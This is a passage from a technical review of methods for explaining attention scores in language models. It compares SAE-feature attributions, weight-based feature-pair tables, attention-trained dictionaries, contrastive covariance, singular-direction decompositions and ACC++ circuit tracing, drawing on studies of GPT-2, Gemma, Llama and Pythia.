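No one seems to have published a count, over many heads and token pairs, of how often the most active feature also contributes the most to the score. We can't estimate this from the HeadVis cases, because Luger and colleagues often find heads by looking at those with extreme values on some metric, and they chose the head for years and line breaks because its jobs were so easy to separate. In other examples, such as Farrell's induction head, the most active feature was the decisive one.

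The nearest large-scale evidence concerns singular directions rather than SAE features. In the Pythia-160M heads that Franco, Loughridge and Crovella examined, one to four of the 64 directions were typically enough to reach the full value of $\tilde s_j$. When they randomly rotated the directions but kept the singular values, contributions were no longer concentrated in a few directions. This count of directions can make a score look simpler than it is, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. With terms of 5, 5, −3 and −3, the total is 4 and the count is one, even though the other three terms are large.

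In their circuit-tracing study, Franco and colleagues removed parts of the residual stream until a head stopped attending to a token. Each part they could remove was one earlier component's output along one singular direction. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the signals they found this way most often used just one direction. Removing some of these signals changed performance on Mary-and-John sentences more than removing random ones did, yet the cosine between the residual vectors before and after removal was close to 0.99. Removing a perpendicular component with 14% of a vector's length, or 2% of its squared length, gives a cosine of 0.99, so the part of the vector that determines attention can be very small.

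Lee and colleagues found something similar in some heads of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out the items in a list belonging to a requested category, such as fruits. Swapping five dimensions of the key vectors between two items moved much of the attention from one to the other, while swapping five random dimensions moved far less. Some attention stayed on the original item, so other features must also have mattered.

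These results make a gap between activation and contribution likely, since most of a vector seems to have little effect on any one head. But the researchers selected the heads and tasks, and they didn't rank SAE features by activation, so the most active feature could still lie largely in the few dimensions that matter.

Anthropic's May 2026 updates include a small test of a related question, whether the texts that activate a feature reveal its effect on the model's answer. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored its rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would give 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, it scored 0.457. Adding information about the tokens each feature promotes and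 the later features it influences improved the score to 0.355. Because the researchers chose lookalikes deliberately, the test shows how hard such cases are, but not how often they occur.

Researchers could now directly count how often the most active feature contributes most to an attention score. Luger and colleagues have released HeadVis code that can divide individual attention scores among feature pairs, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability data, offers head metrics and example texts for open models, including Gemma-3-27B-IT. Researchers could sample heads and token pairs at random and calculate every active feature's contribution to each score. With 80 active features, the most active one would contribute most by chance in about 1 case in 80. The sample would need to include pairs that receive little attention, and the results would need to be reported separately for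 each layer, since Luger and colleagues found that tokens explain attention much better in early layers than in middle ones.

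## Can the features that steer a head be found from the weights alone?

We need a prompt to measure contributions or test deletions, but we can compute the pairwise attention potential, the part of a pair's contribution that comes from the weights, without any text. We can do this for every pair of features in the dictionary and look for the largest values. With 16,384 features, there are about 268 million pairs for each head. Luger and colleagues did a small part of this when they searched for features that one head's key matrix maps close together.

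Such a table shows how well two features align in a head but leaves out how active they are, which is the opposite weakness to a ranking by activation. In the running example, the potential is 0.45 for U and B, 0.2 for V and B, −0.15 for U and C, and 0.05 for U and A. V and B rank second, but on that prompt they contribute only 0.8 to the score, compared with 2.0 from U and A and −3.0 from U and C.

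### Feature tables for Gemma 2

A forum post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, presents tables of this kind for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Its author took the 16,000 decoder directions of an SAE for the previous layer, multiplied them by the learned weights of the normalisation step, and passed them through each head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

Many of the largest entries in one head, number 7, paired a feature with itself. Others formed groups of four, such as this one:

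| | Key: legal terms | Key: structured data |
|---|---|---|
| Query: legal terms | 0.324 | −0.316 |
| Query: structured data | −0.334 | 0.323 |

The author interprets these groups as mutual exclusion, since each feature raises the attention score when paired with itself and lowers it when paired with the other. The four values are nearly equal in magnitude, as they would be if the head mapped the two features to opposite ends of a single line. They may therefore all reflect a single property of the head.

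Head 0 was harder to interpret. Its largest entries were about a third the size of head 7's. One query feature, labelled as numerical patterns in lists, appeared in 14 of the top 31 entries, paired with features as unrelated as the Hall of Fame and properties of surfaces. The author suspects that some features recur because the normalisation weights amplify them.

The post describes the connections as "often (somewhat) meaningful", and the tables of what heads copy as easier to interpret than the tables of what they match. Interpretation is difficult partly because many of the labels are, in the author's view, poor. The dictionary is also small for a model whose vectors have about 2,000 entries, so a single feature may cover several unrelated things.

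The tables leave out rotary positions, which is a serious gap for head 0. To test the effect of distance on that head, the author used the SAE's bias as a stand-in for an average token and computed its attention score with itself at different distances. Head 0 turned out to attend mostly to the previous token, so position may matter more to it than any pair of features. The author also ignored the MLP between the attention heads and the next SAE, but this affects only the tables of what heads copy. The author never checked the tables by running the model on text, so they don't show whether any large entry changes where a head attends.

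### Query specialists and key hubs

Liu and Deng turned the same idea into definitions that they could apply to whole dictionaries and then test. They used SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and matched the features of each layer with the heads of the next. For query feature $j$ and key feature $i$, the score in a given head is

$$s_{ji} = \frac{(W_Q\,N(d_j))\cdot(W_K\,N(d_i))}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

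where $N$ is the model's normalisation, applied to each decoder direction on its own. $W_Q N(d_j)$ is the feature's query participation, or how it would change what a token looks for. $W_K N(d_i)$ is its key participation, or how it would change what a token offers to later ones.

A high score means little if other keys score just as high, so Liu and Deng apply softmax across the whole dictionary:

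$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{jm}}}$$

This simulates the attention that feature $j$ would pay to feature $i$ if every feature in the dictionary were a token. They then define two roles:

- A feature is a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, the ten largest shares of attention that it pays add up to more than 0.95.
- A feature is a *key hub* if, in at least one head, the ten largest shares of attention that it receives average more than 0.25.

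The definitions differ because softmax makes each query's attention sum to 1 across keys but doesn't limit the total attention a key receives. A query can easily concentrate on a few keys. To be a hub, a feature must attract at least three queries, since each can give it at most 1.

The table shows the average share of features per layer that met each definition:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
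|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hubs | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

The term "specialist" is too generous if it covers more than half of all features. It covers so many partly because a feature only has to qualify in one head. Gemma-2-9B has 16 heads per layer, so if a feature had an independent 5% chance of qualifying in each, it would have about a 56% chance of qualifying in at least one.

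The simulation also exaggerates how selective features are. Normalising a direction on its own stretches it to the length of a whole residual stream vector, but on a real token a feature supplies only part of that vector. If two features each supply a fifth of their vector's length, their actual contribution is a twenty-fifth of $s_{ji}$. A simulated lead of 5 points over another key (148 times as much attention) would shrink to 0.2 points (1.2 times as much).

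Liu and Deng suggest several reasons for Llama's lower figures. One is that its dictionary has 32,768 features, twice as many as the one for Gemma-2-9B, so each key competes with more others. This probably explains only a little of the difference. If ten keys hold 95% of a query's attention and the number of other keys doubles, the ten still hold about 90%. Yet when Liu and Deng lowered the threshold to 0.90, only 11.7% of Llama's features qualified.

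They also suggest that a larger dictionary may split one direction $x$ into two features, $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, each with a proportionally lower score. But their derivation leaves out normalisation, and normalising each direction would cancel $\alpha$. Splitting could still lower the scores if the new features pointed in different directions.

In both Gemma models, the number of specialists and hubs rises and falls every two layers, which suggests that the definitions reflect a real property of the models. Gemma-2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that can attend to the whole text. The calculation doesn't include this limit on distance, so the alternation must be present in the weights or the SAEs. Llama has no such alternation, and its counts don't oscillate.

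### Deleting the features that the weights pick out

Liu and Deng then checked whether these features affect attention when the model reads real text. For each feature, they took the text on Neuronpedia that activates it most strongly and deleted the feature at the token where it peaked. As a baseline, they deleted another feature active on the same token. Its decoder direction had nearly the same length, but it met neither definition in any head. They measured the effects of both deletions in the head where the feature being tested had the strongest role.

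For a query specialist, they compared the token's attention pattern before and after the deletion using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For a key hub, they measured the change in the average attention it received from later tokens. They ran 35 sweeps on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but none on Gemma-2-2B. Each sweep covered one role in one layer, with up to 100 pairs of features.

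| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps | 18 | 17 |
| Median effect of chosen feature | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.0001 to 0.0029 |
| Median effect of baseline feature | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 |
| Median ratio within pairs | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Share of pairs where chosen feature had the larger effect | 93% to 100% | 88% to 98% |

This result illustrates the difference between activity and effect, because both features in a pair are active on the same token, but deleting one usually changes the head's attention far more than deleting the other. It also suggests that the formula can still work without rotary positions, since the heads in the test used them.

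But it doesn't show that a less active feature can matter more. Each chosen feature was at its peak activation, while its baseline only had to be active, and Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the directions but not the activations. Deleting a feature changes the scores in proportion to its activation, and for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in scores. The typical ratio of about 100 for query specialists therefore corresponds to scores changing about ten times as much. If the chosen features were typically ten times as active as their baselines, that alone could explain the ratio.

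Taking the square root in the same way turns the full range of 43 to 2,161 into about 7 to 46, similar to the range for key hubs, whose measure isn't squared. Dividing each hub's effect by its activation, and each specialist's effect by the square of its activation, would show how much of the gap comes from the weights.

The absolute effects range from small to substantial. If a token splits its attention equally between two keys, a KL divergence of 0.010 would correspond to a shift from 50–50 to about 57–43, and one of 0.246 to about 81–19. Most sweeps were nearer the lower end. For hubs, a change of 0.001 is an average over 50 to 80 later tokens, so it adds up to between 0.05 and 0.08 of one token's attention. Liu and Deng report the size of this change but not its sign, so their figures show that hubs affect attention but not that they always attract it.

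Testing each feature on the text where it is most active also limits how far the results apply. At a tenth of its peak activation, a query specialist would change the scores a tenth as much and the KL divergence about a hundredth as much. On ordinary text, many of these features may have little effect.

The test also doesn't check the pairs in the table. A specialist's definition depends on ten particular key features, but Liu and Deng measured the change in the whole attention pattern, whether or not any of those ten were present. A stricter test would use texts that contain a predicted partner and check whether attention to it falls after the deletion.

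### Features with clear tokens

Liu and Deng tested whether the features with the clearest meanings also matter most for attention. To measure clarity without using any text, they passed each feature's decoder direction through the matrix that turns the final residual stream into predictions, which shows the tokens the feature promotes. They called a feature semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on few of them. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met these criteria. Labels from a language model given only the top tokens largely matched theirs.

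For each feature, they then added up its ten highest scores $s_{ji}$ in every head, once as a query and once as a key. In most layers of both Gemma models, semantic features had lower totals than the rest. The two groups overlapped a great deal, but they differed most among the highest totals, where features without clear tokens were much more common. A search for attention features among those with the clearest token lists would therefore tend to miss the features with the highest totals.

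Llama's early layers reverse this relation. Features there rarely promote a clear set of output tokens, but Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder with the model's token embeddings and found that many respond to a clear set of input tokens. These features can have higher attention totals than the rest, which Liu and Deng explain by arguing that registering incoming tokens for later use relies heavily on attention. In Llama's later layers, as in Gemma, features that promote a clear set of output tokens have lower attention totals than the rest.

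These totals come from scores before softmax, which is a weakness for query features. Adding the same amount to all of a query feature's scores would raise its total without changing any attention weight. Liu and Deng recognise this when they explain why Llama's average scores are negative in almost every layer. But it also weakens their finding that attention activity peaks in the middle layers, because they measure activity by each query feature's average score over all keys, which softmax cancels. Subtracting this average from each query feature's scores before comparing features or layers would fix the problem.

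### What a pair could do and what it does

A table made from weights includes pairs of features that never occur together. Such a pair could have the highest score in the dictionary and never affect an attention pattern. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows how misleading large weights can be. It rewrites a one-layer model as 331 million direct connections between interpretable parts, then measures how much a connection affects the model's output and whether it improves predictions.

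For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection only makes the model's predictions worse. It exists because the model has to fit thousands of tokens into vectors with 256 entries, which forces some unrelated tokens to overlap. An attention head has even less room, with 64 entries in this model.

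Across the model, the size of a connection's weight was a poor guide to its importance. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only about 0.01 from 3.38. Removing the 70% with the smallest weights raised the loss more. Some large weights did matter, though. A feature for Chinese text had its strongest connections to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections were helpful.

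The connections that set attention scores followed the same general pattern, although they affected the output less than the connections leading directly to it. They linked tokens and positions, not SAE features, so the exact figures may not carry over to feature tables, but the cause of the pattern, too many directions in too small a space, also applies to SAE features.

The obvious remedy is to weight each potential by how active the two features are together. If $\mathbb{E}[g_j f_i]$ is the average product of their activations over many pairs of query and key tokens, then, leaving aside rotary positions and changes in normalisation, the pair's average contribution is

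$$\bar p_{ji} = \mathbb{E}[g_j\,f_i]\;s_{ji}$$

where $s_{ji}$ now uses the original decoder directions. A pair that never occurs together gets zero. The average can still hide a pair that is rare but decisive when it occurs, so it helps to record the largest contribution as well.

Either number requires running the model on a lot of text, which gives up the method's main attraction. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to measure effects on the output in their tiny model. Another option is to train a sparse mask that keeps only the pairs a head needs, an approach Lee and colleagues credit to Wynroe and Sharkey. For a large model, the weights are probably most useful for drawing up a shortlist of features, which researchers can then check by deleting those features while the model runs on ordinary text.

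## Can a decomposition be built around what attention uses?

Most of the features so far came from SAEs trained to reconstruct a vector, and researchers worked out afterwards which of them affect attention. An alternative is to start from attention and look for the parts of the query and key that it depends on.

### What an SAE learns to keep

An SAE's training loss measures the squared length of the reconstruction error, so an error counts the same in every direction, whether or not any head reads that direction. In the running example, the vector that A adds to the key has a squared length of 98, while B's has a squared length of 3.9. Leaving out A would add 25 times as much to the loss as leaving out B, so an SAE that could keep only one of them would keep A, even though B contributes more than twice as much to the score.

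Wynroe and Sharkey argue in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) that most of the variation in queries and keys is "attention-irrelevant variance", meaning variation that attention ignores. Their reason is that softmax gives a low-scoring key almost no weight whether its score is low or very low. Even an SAE trained on key vectors therefore uses capacity to represent differences that barely affect the attention weights.

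In the discussion under the post, they describe briefly trying dictionaries that reconstructed queries and keys in the ordinary way. These needed about 16,000 features to reproduce attention patterns as well as the post's method did with 2,400. They had not tuned the larger dictionaries carefully, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Training on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey trained two dictionaries together for a layer of GPT-2 Small. Both take the normalised residual stream as input. One outputs the query vectors of all twelve heads, and the other outputs their key vectors. The main loss compares the attention patterns computed from these outputs with the model's own patterns, and training also favours using few features. Representing a direction that never affects the pattern does not reduce the main loss.

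Training also includes an auxiliary loss for reconstructing the queries and keys themselves. This loss stabilizes early training and determines the rotation of the queries and keys, which the attention pattern can't do because rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

The dictionaries alone don't show which query features matter to which key features. For that, Wynroe and Sharkey computed the pairwise attention potential for every pair in every head and trained a mask over the resulting table. With $m_{ji}$ as the mask value for a pair in a given head, and leaving out biases, the score becomes

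$$\hat s = \sum_{j,i} m_{ji}\,\frac{g_j f_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i)}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Here $e_j$ and $d_i$ are already in the head's query and key space. Every $m_{ji}$ starts at 1. A penalty pushes the values towards 0, while a KL divergence term, which measures the difference from the true pattern, keeps them from falling for the pairs necessary to reproduce that pattern.

They applied this to layers 2, 6 and 10. Each dictionary had 2,400 features, of which only 14 to 20 were active on a typical token. Two tokens therefore form about 200 to 400 pairs of active features, compared with 6,400 when 80 features are active on each token. The full table has about 69 million entries across the twelve heads, and the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of them, less than 0.1%.

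The 99.9% figure overstates how selective the heads are. Between 80% and 95% of the features were dead (practically never active), and the mask can remove any pair that includes a dead feature without losing anything. That leaves 120 to 480 live features on each side, or between about 170,000 and 2.8 million entries that could matter. The mask kept somewhere between 1% and 30% of those.

Wynroe and Sharkey suspect that so many features died partly because attention uses few features and partly because they trained the dictionaries imperfectly. When they inserted the rebuilt patterns into the model, it kept almost all of its performance, measured against a baseline with the patterns zeroed out. This test is lenient because, as they note, removing the patterns does less harm than removing other components.

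Some of the surviving pairs are easy to interpret. One joins months on the query side to numbers on the key side, presumably to complete a date. On Mary-and-John sentences, the most active pair was the same in two heads with opposite effects, a name mover and a head that lowers the probability of the name it attends to. Both heads can therefore find names in the same way and differ only in what they do with them. A second query feature, for titles that a name should follow, also matched the key-side feature for names. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that GPT-2 may have several name-mover heads because there are several reasons to attend to a name.

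The pair table also helped explain a query feature whose label was uninformative. The feature was active on a large share of tokens, and the texts that activated it most had no obvious theme. In several heads, one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Heads often attend to that token when there is no useful information to move, so the query feature seems to switch these heads off. A head's default behaviour can therefore come from a feature as well as from a bias, as it did in the head that attends to square brackets.

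Many other features and pairs remained hard to interpret. Wynroe and Sharkey also warn that interpreting a pair from the texts that most activate its features is probably even more error-prone than interpreting a single feature this way. The full table of pairs could become too large in bigger models, since training has to start with the whole table. A reader was also concerned that the features may mix position with meaning, which is plausible because GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream.

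A good match between patterns doesn't prove that the model computes its scores from these pairs, because different sets of features could produce the same pattern. To help settle this, one could apply the stricter test suggested earlier for QK attributions and subtract a surviving pair's contribution from the original model's score.

### Comparing matches with mismatches

Lee and colleagues avoid training altogether. They choose a property in advance, such as an item's category, and compare keys that match the query on that property with keys that don't. The contrastive covariance is

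$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^\top \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

The product $q\,k^\top$ is a table of every query entry multiplied by every key entry. Averaging it over many examples shows which query entries vary together with which key entries.

Their artificial task shows why the subtraction isolates one property. Suppose the query is $q = Q_1z_1 + Q_2z_2$ and the key is $k = K_1z_1' + K_2z_2'$. Here $z_1$ is the property of interest, $z_2$ is everything else, and the matrices include the head's projections. Multiplying out $q\,k^\top$ gives four terms. The two that mix $z_1$ with $z_2$ average to zero, because the variables are independent and have a mean of zero. The term with only $z_2$ is the same for matches and mismatches, because both keys share the same $z_2'$, so it cancels. What remains is

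$$\Delta C = Q_1\left(\mathbb{E}[z_1z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1z_1'^\top]\right)K_1^\top$$

where $z_1'$ comes from the mismatching keys. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the query-side and key-side directions that carry $z_1$. Lee and colleagues estimate the property's dimension by counting how many singular values account for 99% of their total squared size.

These directions show where queries and keys vary together, which isn't necessarily what raises the score. If $\sigma_r$, $u_r$ and $v_r$ now stand for the singular values and directions of $\Delta C$, the average gap in the unscaled score between matches and mismatches is

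$$\mathbb{E}[q\cdot k\mid\text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q\cdot k\mid\text{mismatch}] = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(u_r\cdot v_r)$$

A large $\sigma_r$ adds nothing to the gap if $u_r$ and $v_r$ are perpendicular. The directions therefore need a causal test, and Lee and colleagues use swaps. They exchange the parts of two keys that lie in the key-side subspace, leave the rest of both keys alone, and measure how much attention moves from one key to the other:

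$$\tilde k_a = k_a + P(k_b-k_a), \qquad \tilde k_b = k_b + P(k_a-k_b)$$

Here $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace.

In the artificial task, the method recovered the correct dimensions as long as the head had room for both variables. One variable consisted of three numbers, each 1 or −1, so it had eight possible values. In a 16-dimensional head, for example, the keys and queries clustered at the eight corners of a cube, with each query at the same corner as its matching keys. Swapping the subspaces of both variables moved all the attention to the other key, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

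When the variables didn't fit in the head, the method no longer recovered their dimensions. The comparison with random subspaces also becomes less informative as the variables fill the head, because swapping a random subspace then replaces nearly the whole key.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues applied the method to the heads that pick out list items of a requested category. Each of five categories needed only one direction, and these directions form the five-dimensional subspace used in the swap experiment described earlier. They then studied prompts in which objects are in lettered boxes and the model must say which box holds the jam. A head could find the right box by order (the jam came second, so it is in the second box) or by the identity of the object.

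They isolated order by always asking about the same object and shuffling the objects' positions. They isolated identity by pairing each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. They also ran swap tests for categories and boxes in Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

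To see how much of a score these properties explain, they split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. Multiplying each part by a key gives three terms that sum exactly to the score. In the running example, a subspace that contained only U would explain 3.6 of the 4.4 score. Like a row sum in the pair table, the 3.6 includes U's interactions with everything on the key side, even the constant. Any overlap between the subspaces counts towards whichever part the researchers remove first.

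Lee and colleagues plot this division for an example sentence. A visible part of many scores remains unexplained, but they don't say how large that part is on average. Identity accounts for more of the scores than order does here, although they note that this may be because the identity subspace is larger. The plot also shows partial mistakes that the final attention pattern could hide, such as an order term that favours the wrong box.

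The method can find only properties someone thought to look for, and a chosen property may not be the unit the head uses. For example, in the artificial task, heads with enough room split one variable into its separate coordinates. Varying one property alone is also harder in real text. Fruits differ from vehicles in many ways besides their category, and any of those differences could end up in $\Delta C$.

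### Why a head's singular directions might be features

The singular value decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ needs neither new training nor a chosen property. As shown earlier, its terms add up to the score, but this would be true for any matrix and doesn't make the directions meaningful.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella prove that the directions are meaningful in a simple case. Suppose a head should attend exactly when feature $x$ is present in the query token and feature $y$ is present in the key token. After training, $W_Q^\top W_K$ has a single pair of singular directions:

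$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}y$$

$\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x_ix_i^\top$ over all features that query tokens can contain, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same for key tokens. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity, and $u$ and $v$ point exactly along $x$ and $y$.

If the features are spread unevenly, the head also has to distinguish $x$ from features that overlap it. For example, let $x=(1,0)$ and the only other feature be $(0.6,0.8)$. The formula gives $u=(0.8,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the other feature and has a cosine of 0.8 with $x$. In this respect, a singular direction is more like an SAE's encoder direction than its decoder direction.

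Their toy model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the features and head weights trained together. The head had to match 20 pairs of features. All 20 pairs ended up aligned with singular directions, and these features became nearly perpendicular to the rest. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the features and trained only the head. Even when they spread the features about as unevenly as SAE features in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75.

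Singular directions have two mathematical limits. First, they are perpendicular to each other and number at most $d_{head}$, so if a head uses thousands of features, they can't each have their own direction. When the toy head had more features to match than dimensions, some features shared directions, although most singular directions still aligned with a feature. Second, if two pairs of features have equal singular values, we can rotate their directions together without changing the weights, so only the plane they span is meaningful. The 20 pairs in the toy model had different target strengths, which avoids such ties.

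In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) computed all 64 terms of each attention score in GPT-2 Small and discarded the largest set whose sum was zero or less. They typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three, on both Mary-and-John sentences and ordinary text. The number of terms kept suited each head's job. A previous-token head mainly used one direction, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as we'd expect if it has to compare the tokens' whole identities.

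The kept directions also show how much of a vector is irrelevant. Franco and Crovella ranked earlier heads by their contribution to a name-mover head's score. When they counted all 64 directions, many heads ranked highly, and those that earlier research had identified as important didn't stand out. One of these known heads clearly stood out when they counted only the kept directions.

However, this rule leaves out large terms that cancel, as does the count of directions in Pythia-160M. In the running example, the rule would keep only B, because the contributions of A, C and the constant add up to zero.

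### The smallest signal that stops the attention

A direction shows what a head responds to, but not which part of the model wrote the information there. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents a way to search for the source. Given a head that attends from one token to another, the method looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

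Softmax complicates the search because removing something from the query changes the score of every key. Franco and Crovella therefore work with relative attention, the difference $\tilde s_j$ between one key's score and the average of the others. It is linear, so it splits into terms as a score does, and it is positive whenever the key receives more than an equal share of the attention.

A key can have high relative attention but a low attention weight. With scores of 1, 3 and −10, the first key has a relative attention of 4.5 but a weight of only 0.12. Lowering the third score to −20 would raise the first key's relative attention to 9.5 and barely change its weight. Relative attention therefore brings back some of the attention-irrelevant variance, because it increases when the score of a key that already had almost no weight falls further.

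Franco and Crovella first take the smallest set of singular directions whose terms add up to the relative attention. They then take the smallest set of earlier components whose outputs along those directions add up to the relative attention. Repeating this for each earlier head traces a circuit from a single run of the model.

They also found what they call control signals, which make heads attend to the first token. These signals appeared on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and Crovella describe "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads". This fits with Wynroe and Sharkey's off-switch feature, which also affected several heads.

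In 2026, Franco and colleagues replaced relative attention with the exact softmax weight in a method called ACC++. For each attended token, it works as follows:

1. Split every earlier component's output along the head's singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
2. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight. They use integrated gradients, which averages the weight's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
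3. Remove the top-ranked candidate and recompute the weight.
4. Continue down the ranking until the weight falls below a threshold.

The resulting circuits are much smaller. The table compares the average number of connections per prompt under the 2025 method and ACC++.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 639 → 154 | 354 → 147 | 7,086 → 215 |
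| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 263 → 28 | 132 → 52 | 806 → 7 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 594 → 81 | 177 → 88 | – |

Removing signals cumulatively also handles redundancy better than deleting one feature at a time, because ACC++ also removes any second signal that could sustain the attention alone. But ACC++ selects signals that support the attention, so it would miss one like feature C, which lowers the score. Its greedy order also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

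Singular directions have no labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the token pairs that activated it most. They then tested whether a language-model judge accepted the description more often for those pairs than for random ones. Among signals from 100 Mary-and-John prompts, 63% passed in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. They note that a description can pass by being better than noise without being good. The share is lowest in the largest of the three models, which is discouraging for describing signals in much larger ones.

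Some descriptions help explain known heads. A name-mover head in GPT-2 attends to "Kelly" in the prompt "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads mark that token with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, the same head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. Ge and colleagues similarly found, using sparse dictionaries, that the head used a feature for a name after "and". Agreement between different methods makes it more likely that the model uses this information.

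Franco and colleagues still set the threshold in ACC++ with a rule of thumb. The method can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce it.

### What each method requires

| Method | Needed in advance | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution with ordinary SAEs | An SAE for the residual stream | Reconstruction errors and many small pair contributions |
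| Dictionaries trained on attention patterns | Two new dictionaries and a mask for each layer | Errors in the rebuilt pattern and features with no clear meaning |
| Contrastive covariance | A chosen property and prompts that vary it | Everything else that affects the score |
| Singular directions | The model's weights and one run on the prompt | What many directions mean, and signals that lower the score |

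Singular directions are the easiest place to start when explaining one surprising score, because their terms add up exactly and nothing needs training. Contrastive covariance is better for checking a specific hypothesis, such as whether a head uses an item's category. Wynroe and Sharkey's method requires the most preparation, but it is the only one of these that learns a reusable list of feature pairs from the attention patterns.

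We can also combine the methods. Once we know that a few singular directions account for a score, the product $f_i\,(v_r\cdot d_i)$ is how much each SAE feature contributes along key-side direction $v_r$. We can use those features to label unlabeled directions, and the part of the key that no feature accounts for is what the SAE missed.

No one seems to have compared all these methods on the same attention scores. A name-mover head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small would be a good test case, because Wynroe and Sharkey have already studied it, as have Franco and Crovella.

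### Changing the attention layer

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attention layer with one that is easier to decompose. The new layer has thousands of small heads, of which only 64 are active per token in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each small head writes along a single direction, so what it copies is simple, but the scores are still complicated. Performance dropped when the researchers gave the heads fewer query and key dimensions, so they kept the original 64 or 128 dimensions and made groups of small heads share the same query and key weights. The replacement for a Pythia-160M layer has about 6,000 small heads but only 96 sets of these weights, compared with 12 in the original layer. He and colleagues list this sharing as a major limitation. They suggest that some scores may need many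 dimensions, since an induction head has to match many "previous token" features. About a quarter of the small heads did work that the original model spreads over several heads, so explaining a score in one original head may give only part of the reason for a behaviour.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead reduce the number of scores that need explaining. They continue training a trained model with a gate on each connection between two tokens, and penalise open gates as long as the model's prediction loss stays close to the original. GPT-2 then used 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2, explaining 90% of the influence of one feature on another took 16.1 times fewer query-key token pairs on average. For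 "The opposite of 'large' is", five such pairs carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", and features for "opposite" and "large" shaped their keys. In Kamath and colleagues' French example, "opposite" was on the query side, so the two models may solve the task differently. Each remaining score still needs one of the decompositions above, and the explanation applies to the retrained model, not necessarily the original. The gates also change what a score does. A gate's chance of opening depends on the unscaled score itself, not its difference from other scores, so a constant that softmax would cancel can now determine whether a connection exists.

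## When does a changed score alter where the head attends and what the model says?

A feature can supply much of an attention score without changing the model's answer, because the score affects the answer only through softmax, the value vectors and the later layers.

### From the score to the attention weight

The key token in the running example scores 4.4. Suppose the query can attend to only one other token, which scores 2.4. The key token's score is 2.0 higher, so softmax gives it a weight of 0.88. The table shows the effect of deleting features. Its last row assumes that A also contributes 2.0 to the other token's score.

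| Deletion | First key's score | Rival's score | Weight on first key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| B from the first key | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| A from the first key | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| C from the first key | 7.4 | 2.4 | 0.99 |
| A from both keys | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.88 |

Deleting C changes the score more than deleting A does, but it changes the weight much less, because the weight was already close to its maximum of 1. Deleting A from both keys does not change the attention pattern. If the first key had been 10 points ahead, deleting B would have cut its lead to 5.6 and still left its weight above 0.99.

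The effect of deleting a feature also depends on the number of rival keys. With 100 rivals that each score 2.4, the first key's weight is only 0.07. Deleting B can then lower the weight by at most 0.07, while deleting C raises it to 0.60. C now has the largest effect on the attention pattern, although the contributions are the same as before.

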